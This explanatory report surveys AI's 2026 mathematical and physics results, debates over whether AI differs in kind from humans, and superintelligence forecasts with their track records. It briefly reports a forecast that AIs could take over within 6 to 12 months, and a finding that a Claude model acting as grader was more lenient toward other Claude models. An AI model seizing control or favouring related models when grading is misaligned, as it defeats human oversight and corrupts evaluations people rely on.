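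Small edges add up only when there are many decisions, the mistakes are mostly independent and rivals don't adapt. An insurer or a trading firm can meet the first two conditions for a while. A government deciding whether to go to war makes that decision once, and a forecaster who says 70% instead of 60% will rarely change what it does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now stress a different limit, the slow pace at which people and organisations change. That would hold back AI's effects even in fields where its abilities could still improve greatly.

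## Do the AI systems of 2026 show a difference in kind?

It is possible to do much better at mathematics than humans have, and in 2026 AI began to do so. The early results were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described a team that had tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases and equalled it in 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert might have got any one of those results with a few months' work. By the end of November, AI had answered questions that experts had failed to answer for decades, including one from 1859.

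### The Navier–Stokes equations

For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth, or whether part of the fluid can speed up without limit in finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that a flow can "blow up" in this way.

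According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, at a cost of several million dollars. Another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If all the agents ran throughout, they ran for a total of 880,000 hours, about as many as 440 people work in a year.

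The strategy came from the human mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up, but their method needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents overcame that last obstacle. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just used AI and a similar method on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation, which OpenAI denies, that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of their progress. But *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it began after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Even such a rumour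 helps, because it suggests that a solution is within reach.

It is less clear how well people can follow the proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. The theorem is still proved, but someone who studies the written proof may not be learning the argument that the computer checked. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again relying heavily on AI, proved that a flow can blow up with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the strategy of that proof is broadly clear and that specialists had expected it might work.

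### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single straight line, except for some that are easy to find. The zeta function is closely tied to the prime numbers, so the hypothesis, if true, puts tight limits on how irregularly the primes can be spread.

In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI released 377 results, including a proof of the weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which says that no zero comes within some fixed distance of the edge of the region where zeros can occur. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, and of a more general version, that he had found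 with Claude.

Alpöge's expertise mattered a great deal. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he guided Claude through repeated attempts, whereas almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt. He says that he could no longer follow Claude near the end, and that he published the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a readable version, because Claude's attempts to write one ran to over 250,000 pages. Reading that many would take nearly 14 years at fifty pages a day. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

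The proof, which for a few days looked impossible for any person ever to read, now has a much shorter version. Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted it on 25 November, and its "readable edition" has about 300,000 lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). If the 250,000 pages shrank in the same proportion, about 4,400 would be left, less than half the length of the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Rubinstein has also used AI to write a 265-page guide, though the draft of 22 November still rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Distilling the ideas is well within what people can do, even if it takes years, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

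### Two results about computation

Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps by the school method. Decades of research had cut the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. In November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean.

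Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two matrices with a million rows each would take about 170 trillion steps at the old exponent and 32 trillion at the new one. People had therefore worked hard on a basic problem for decades without reaching the limit. But the limit is now known, so no superintelligence will beat it.

The other result concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square matrix. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 matrix, both formulas have more than two billion billion terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no efficient way to compute the permanent by addition and multiplication. Specialists write this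 as VP ≠ VNP and regard it as a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem.

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the result, which is that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n-by-n matrix grows at least as fast as

2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)),

where *c* is a positive constant. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. OpenAI released its own proof, with a slightly weaker bound, about four hours later. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese news report, Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. No mathematician had yet checked the whole proof by hand, but the broad method is recognisable. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says both papers seem to use a difficult kind of compression followed by diagonalization,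 one of the oldest techniques in the field.

Aaronson also describes a case in which people fully understood an AI's ideas. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They say the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify the argument and then simplify it.

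### Fifty physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from physicists. A world expert on the topic could do a typical one in about a day, but an expert in a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. In one problem, the AI had to find a published calculation about a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. The same task took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

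OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could search the web and run programs, but got no hints. It answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, at an average cost of under three dollars. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, but the model was right and had found errors in the human solutions.

The experiment is excellent evidence of breadth and speed, but not of a difference in kind. The range is superhuman, since no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these problems. However, fifty physicists, each working on a problem from their own specialty, could probably finish the whole set in a day or two.

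### Speed, breadth and persistence

Much of the year's AI mathematics also seems to come from wide knowledge of existing work and tireless searching. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts who studied the proof found no new concepts in it, only hidden connections between old ones. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio similarly said that the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. AI-assisted searches also recently set a record for elliptic curves, a family of equations that matter in cryptography. They raised the highest known "rank", a measure of how rich a curve's solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32, but Quanta Magazine reported that they used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

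It can be hard to tell whether an AI's idea is new. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that OpenAI didn't properly credit earlier ideas in its October papers. Readers then have to work out for themselves which steps are new.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof isn't the deepest part of mathematics. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and most symbolic manipulation after that, and proof is next. He places asking good questions and founding new fields above proof.

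Ord argues that choosing good questions matters partly because there are so many possible ones. More possible mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. If a machine had been working through every string of symbols from a 50-character alphabet since the Big Bang, settling one each microsecond, it would have finished the strings of 13 characters but not those of 14. A mathematician therefore has to go more or less straight to the interesting questions. Ord adds that a good question already contains most of the information in the theorem that answers it, since a yes or no supplies only one more bit.

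Ord considers new fields even more important, because they give people new questions to ask. He thinks someone could have explained the central ideas of curved, higher-dimensional and fractal geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, with drawings in the sand, yet two thousand years passed before anyone thought of them. People could always have understood these ideas, but they were very unlikely to find them in any given year. A mind that routinely found such ideas would have a very large practical advantage over us.

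Ord says there is "very little evidence" that AI can do either of these things, though he doesn't claim that it never will. He wrote in August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, but those results add little evidence because people had posed both questions long before. Finding a long proof, such as that of the Riemann hypothesis, also requires deciding which intermediate statements are worth proving, which is arguably a way of asking good questions. But this is easier to learn than Ord's kind of questioning, because a bad intermediate statement eventually turns out not to help with the proof.

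Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem even without being able to ask powerful questions or find new fields. He agrees that AI has progressed most in the parts of mathematics where answers are easy to check. He thinks AI got this far through "incredible persistence" and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring subjects, and that these strengths will matter even more in AI research.

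Patel concedes Ord's factual claim but disputes its importance. He is right that AI can do much valuable work on questions people have already asked. But that makes today's AI look more like a very large and fast research team than a new kind of mathematician.

### Is it already a practical difference in kind?

Other people find that description too modest. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". De Toffoli and Duede (2026) take up that remark in *After Math* when they ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics. According to 张, Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs go far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. If generations of the world's best mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it may seem pedantic to insist that they only needed more time.

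The proof came sooner than people expected. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026. In March Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The first analyses suggest that the proof makes a new connection, since it seems to draw on large parts of modern number theory, but nobody understands it well enough yet to rule out a new type of mathematics as well.

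A surprising result shows a practical difference in kind only if no feasible amount of extra time or people would have produced it. The Navier–Stokes proof probably fails this test. Two people had already worked out most of the approach, and 440 working years is roughly the effort of a large university department over a decade. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the job themselves, which suggests that doing so had seemed possible.

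The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the better candidate for a difference in kind, but the 167 years of failed attempts are weaker evidence than they seem. If the proof needs tools from the last 50 years, nobody before about 1976 had a fair chance of finding it. The proof was also partly Alpöge's achievement, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

Breadth of knowledge might still produce a practical difference in kind, even without deeper thought. If a proof depends on combining results from five specialties, and no specialist knows more than two of them, there could be far too many combinations for a community to try. A system that knows all five might find the connection quickly. Something like this may have happened with the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody will be able to judge until people understand the argument well enough to say how surprising its crucial combinations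 were.

AI has also left some famous problems unsolved. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to solve it soon, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*.

### Uneven ability

Most of these successes came on tasks where a computer can check the answer. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke et al., 2026) tested AI on work that is much harder to check. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. The AI got a broad instruction like one a senior scientist might give at the start of a project. It then had to review the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. To pass, it had to get the numerical results right and meet every requirement the physicists considered essential to valid research.

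The researchers tested 22 models in 26 configurations, with three attempts at each task. No configuration passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or about 27%. The physicists reviewed GPT-6 Astra's attempts by hand and found that loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition were the main problems, with gaps in knowledge mattering less. The same model got 49 of Chandra and colleagues' 50 calculations right, so carrying out a physicist's calculation is evidently a different skill from knowing which calculation to do.

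The result is weak only by a very high standard. The original projects took the physicists an average of about 270 days each, and passing even a quarter of them would have been astonishing a few years ago. There was also no comparison group of physicists working on unfamiliar projects, who might have failed many of the tasks too. But a system that greatly exceeded the best humans at virtually everything should do far better.

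Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Such a system might surpass any human team in one subject and still be far from outperforming humans in "virtually all domains", as Bostrom's definition requires.

### How would anyone recognise a difference in kind?

Ordinary benchmarks stop being useful when AI gets nearly everything right. A system that solves 98% of some class of problems has a 36% chance of a perfect score on a test of 50, so the test can hardly distinguish it from one that never makes a mistake. If the answer key contains one error, a flawless system will score 49. GPT-6 Astra found mistakes in the human solutions, so this is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

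Using AI to grade answers reduces the workload but creates other problems. In FrontierPhysics, an OpenAI model graded every attempt. When You and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as the grader instead, it made almost the same decisions about GPT-6 Astra's work but was more lenient towards other Claude models.

Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check can test an AI without a clever examiner. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if an AI names 300 people, a simple program can quickly check that all 44,850 pairs are friends. Lean can similarly check proofs, provided that people make sure the formal statement means what they intended. However, such problems only measure ability in fields with checkable answers, where AI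 is already strongest. Failure also doesn't necessarily show a lack of ability, because some of these problems may be impossible for anyone to solve quickly.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test of originality, which The Free Press Journal describes in *'It's Soon'* (2026). Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The system couldn't have memorised the answer, and physicists could check its theory against facts such as the small drift in Mercury's orbit that was unexplained in 1911.

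The test would be difficult to run fairly. A single later document in the training data could reveal the answer, as could a question that hinted at curved spacetime. Too little text from before 1911 may survive to train a strong model, so failure might only reflect a lack of data. Most importantly, a system that passed would answer much of Ord's doubt about new ideas, but it would only have matched Einstein, not exceeded every human.

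Researchers could test for a practical difference in kind by taking problems that the newest AI model solves and giving them to an older model with ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much computing power. If the older model's success rate rose steadily, the newer model would only be more efficient. If it stayed at zero, extra time and copies would not close the gap, at least within that budget. Nobody can give mathematicians a thousand times as many hours, but testing AI models this way would show whether such gaps appear as the models improve.

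Direct competition also works when both sides are better than any human judge, because the rules determine who wins. Chess engines are rated by playing each other, and AI systems could likewise compete at trading, or at attacking and defending computer networks. Giving the weaker side more time would again show how much of its disadvantage comes from speed. Ratings based on people's votes for the better answer partly measure what appeals to people, which becomes a poor guide to ability once they can't follow the arguments.

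Ratings also show why there may never be a clear moment when a difference in kind appears. Suppose each new model scores 64% against the one before it, a lead of 100 Elo points. Nobody would call such a modest improvement a new kind of mind. But if the leads add up as the Elo formula assumes, the tenth successor would be 1,000 points ahead of the original, and the original would score about 0.3% against it on average.

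## Who forecasts superintelligence for 2028 to 2030, and how good is their record?

People have forecast dates for superintelligence, though it may arrive too gradually to have a clear first day. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. According to the AI Futures Project, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would exist by 2029. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has since 2001 given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

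Kurzweil and Legg both estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs and when computers would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict human-level supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project still thinks the method has a surprisingly good record, because Kurzweil's and Legg's dates look better today than the ones most of their contemporaries would probably have given. But people tend to remember the early forecasters whose dates still look plausible, and neither Kurzweil's nor Legg's date has come yet.

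The heads of AI companies now give similar dates. Outlook Business reports that Altman, who forecast early superintelligence within a couple of years, admitted such projections could be wrong but said they "bear serious consideration". In the same month, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would completely automate white-collar work within a year to 18 months, according to Angelo's *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (2026). In October, The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and quoted him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." On 25 November, Legg gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

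Others expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, gave his dates on 27 November in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The survey figures in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. A dash in the table marks a forecast with no stated condition.

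| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | – |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Human-level AI | By 2029 | – |
| Legg (2001) | Human-level AGI | 50% by 2028 | – |
| Altman (February 2026) | Early versions of superintelligence | A couple of years away, so about 2028 | Current trajectory continues |
| Altman (February 2026) | More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | Possibly by the end of 2028 | "If we are right" |
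| Suleyman (February 2026) | Complete automation of white-collar work | February to August 2027 | – |
| Expert panel (April–May 2026) | AGI that beats about nine in ten professionals | Median 2050 | AGI comes before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Superforecasters (April–May 2026) | Same | Median 2047 | Same |
| Hassabis (October 2026) | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | – |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
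| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Same |
| Patel (November 2026) | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | AI automates AI research first |
| Mowshowitz (November 2026) | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; a surprise if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 | No slowdown |
| Legg (November 2026) | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% | – |
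| Erdil (November 2026) | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | – |
| Erdil (November 2026) | Full automation | Median 2040 | – |

### What are these dates for?

Hardly anyone in the table is forecasting a mind that differs from ours in kind. Legg's minimal AGI matches an ordinary person. Hassabis's AGI has the full range of human cognitive abilities but need not exceed them. TED-AI and Patel's superintelligence must at least match the best experts, and an SAR has to replace people in only one occupation.

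Altman's line about data centres concerns only quantity, so enough copies of a mediocre AI could make it true.

Erdil sets a higher bar for an intelligence explosion, AI that is better than any human expert, and gives it only about a one-in-five chance before 2029. The AI Futures Project's definition of ASI sets the bar higher still, though it does not require a new kind of mind. In February 2026 two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, expected the step from fully automated coding to ASI to take about one year and two years respectively. Lifland was far from sure, and two months earlier had given a 60% chance that it would take less than three years.

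Some forecasts are about when people could lose control to AI rather than what AI will be able to do. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, who argued in 2018 that AI's impact would grow gradually, now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. A takeover could come before or after several of the milestones in the table.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow it down in 2027 and no SAR appears, that won't show whether the forecast was right or wrong.

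### Surveys, markets and scenarios

Larger groups of experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a commercially available AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI could cost up to five times as much as human labour. This requires less ability than TED-AI, because the 90th percentile is well short of the top, yet the panel's median date is more than 20 years later than the AI Futures Project's forecast.

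The experts' median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which they consider 80% likely. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50% = 40%, rather than 50%. They also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, so the year by which AGI is as likely as not would be around 2057. These calculations treat the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, which is only roughly right. The question was also about when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it is built.

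Earlier surveys also centred on the middle of the century. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the medians in the survey of AI academics, 2047 and 2116, had fallen by 13 and 48 years respectively since a similar survey one year earlier.

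The same academics gave very different answers depending on whether they were asked for the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers. The AI Futures Project thinks the mismatch suggests that most experts haven't thought much about the question.

Readers can also misunderstand what a survey asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel described a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported that the average expert gave it "only a 23% chance". But the question asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to what had happened. An expert who was certain progress would be slower could still answer 23% if they expected that share of their colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025)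 have since corrected the wording of this result in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

Prediction markets give earlier dates than surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts their central estimates in the 2030s. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combined figure of 50% by 2030 from Metaculus and Manifold, a market that mostly uses play money. Both estimates predate the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026.

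Forecasts based on computing power have moved earlier too. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model had a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and a later model by Tom Davidson originally gave 2040 for AGI. The AI Futures Project says that with newer data, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms improved faster than he expected.

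Superforecasters are also more doubtful than AI specialists about a sudden acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI already beat human researchers on month-long projects.

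The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five possible futures for officials to test policies against. In two, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In two others, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the fifth, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to TED-AI. The office gives no probabilities, so this isn't a forecast, but it means the British government considers TED-AI by 2030 plausible enough to plan for.

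### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in public more often than anyone else in the table, and has usually explained why. It began with *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

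| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo: intelligence explosion in 2028. Lifland: superhuman coder in 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 | A new model, in which AI speeds up research less at first |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Coding agents improved faster than expected |
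| August 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | New methods based on coders' speed-up and on revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR, a harder milestone, likely in 2027. TED-AI 35–65% before 2028 | Evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic |

The December revision came mostly from corrections to the model. With Lifland's settings, the old version could give January 2027 as the arrival date for a superhuman coder, which is somewhat more capable than an automated coder. The new version gave December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding is fully automated. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much early AIs would help. Three other changes each added about a year: expecting slower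 growth in computing power and staff, counting the computing power that experiments need, and revising the estimates of several parameters.

New data led to earlier forecast dates in April. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a human expert would need. This length is called the AI's "time horizon". According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

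Those two judgements matter a great deal. In April 2026 the best 80% time horizon was about an hour and a half. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching that would take a little over ten doublings, or nearly five years at 5.5 months per doubling and about three and a half years at 4 months. Requiring three working years instead of one would add another six months. Nobody knows what the right requirement is, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

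Partly for that reason, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods in August. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers, and the other the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's settings, which made him slightly more confident. But the forecasters admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their settings. Their individual ranges were still very wide. Lifland, for example, gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

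Less than three months later, METR published a report on the pace of research inside Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress there about 1.7 times. In Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Their simple extrapolations now put the SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the new figure, the median date was February 2027.

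How far should one surprising report move a forecaster? Suppose the forecasters had fully believed their model, and had given the speed-up a 4% chance of being real. Suppose also that METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After the report, the chance that it is real would be

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

The probability that the speed-up was real would pass 50% only if the report were more than 24 times as likely with a real speed-up as without one. The forecasters must have trusted METR more than in this example, or trusted their own model less. They had good reason to distrust the model, since its dates had already moved by years, both earlier and later.

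Mowshowitz thinks many people who changed their forecast dates in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks these people are changing their minds too quickly. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now believes that growth in computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration.

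### Was *AI 2027* right so far?

People can check a detailed scenario as events unfold. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, using measures such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. In February 2026 they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they put it at about 75%, and in August at 70–90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them.

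Dividing the number of months between April 2025 and an event in the scenario by the pace gives a new date for that event. The scenario has full coding automation about 21 months in and superintelligence about 32 months in. At a pace of 65%, these become 32 and 49 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they become 28 and 43 months, or the summer of 2027 and late 2028. But Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly than they have been. After they allowed for this, their February estimate became mid-2028 for full coding automation and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

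The accuracy of individual predictions varied, and some of the grades depended on the method used. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was well behind. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The time horizon was growing at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which curve one uses, because the original graph contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised February's overall grade from about 65% to 75%.

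The forecasters also graded themselves, though they reported their misses. They say that the Chinese government's consolidation of the country's AI projects, which the scenario placed in mid-2026, seems not to have happened. A more important miss was the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which was behind schedule at the end of 2025, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting size. The later part of the scenario depends more on that speed-up than on revenue or benchmark scores, so the average grade of 75% made the forecast look somewhat better than it was at the time. If the METR report is right, AI's contribution to research has since moved about five months ahead of the scenario.

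### Who else has been right?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with various groups' predictions. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, so several of the forecasts are his own.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
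| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
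| AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Murphy and colleagues reported that their median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts said 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter said 30%.

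Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and not by much.

This is a good reason to give the surveys' dates of 2047 and 2050 less weight. The same panel that produced them expected the best 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. But experts can greatly underestimate progress on benchmarks without being equally wrong about AGI, and we can't work out from Todd's scoring how many years to subtract.

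The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of questions suggests, because most of them depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Todd says that this was unclear in early 2025, and that he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend did continue, so almost anyone who habitually guessed high would have scored well. If progress had slowed, the superforecasters would have scored well instead. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

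### Do company leaders exaggerate?

Altman, Hassabis and Suleyman all have a financial interest in early dates, because investors will pay more for a company that may soon build superintelligence, and talented people will want to work there. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) suggests that such forecasts often fail. By 4 September it had settled five famous predictions and marked four as missed. Three of the misses were Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code that year, and Elon Musk's that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Of the five, only Musk's was about anything close to superintelligence.

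Five forecasts is a small sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest ones. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. Todd's rule of thumb is more useful. He says people would have done pretty well to expect whatever company leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as the leaders said.

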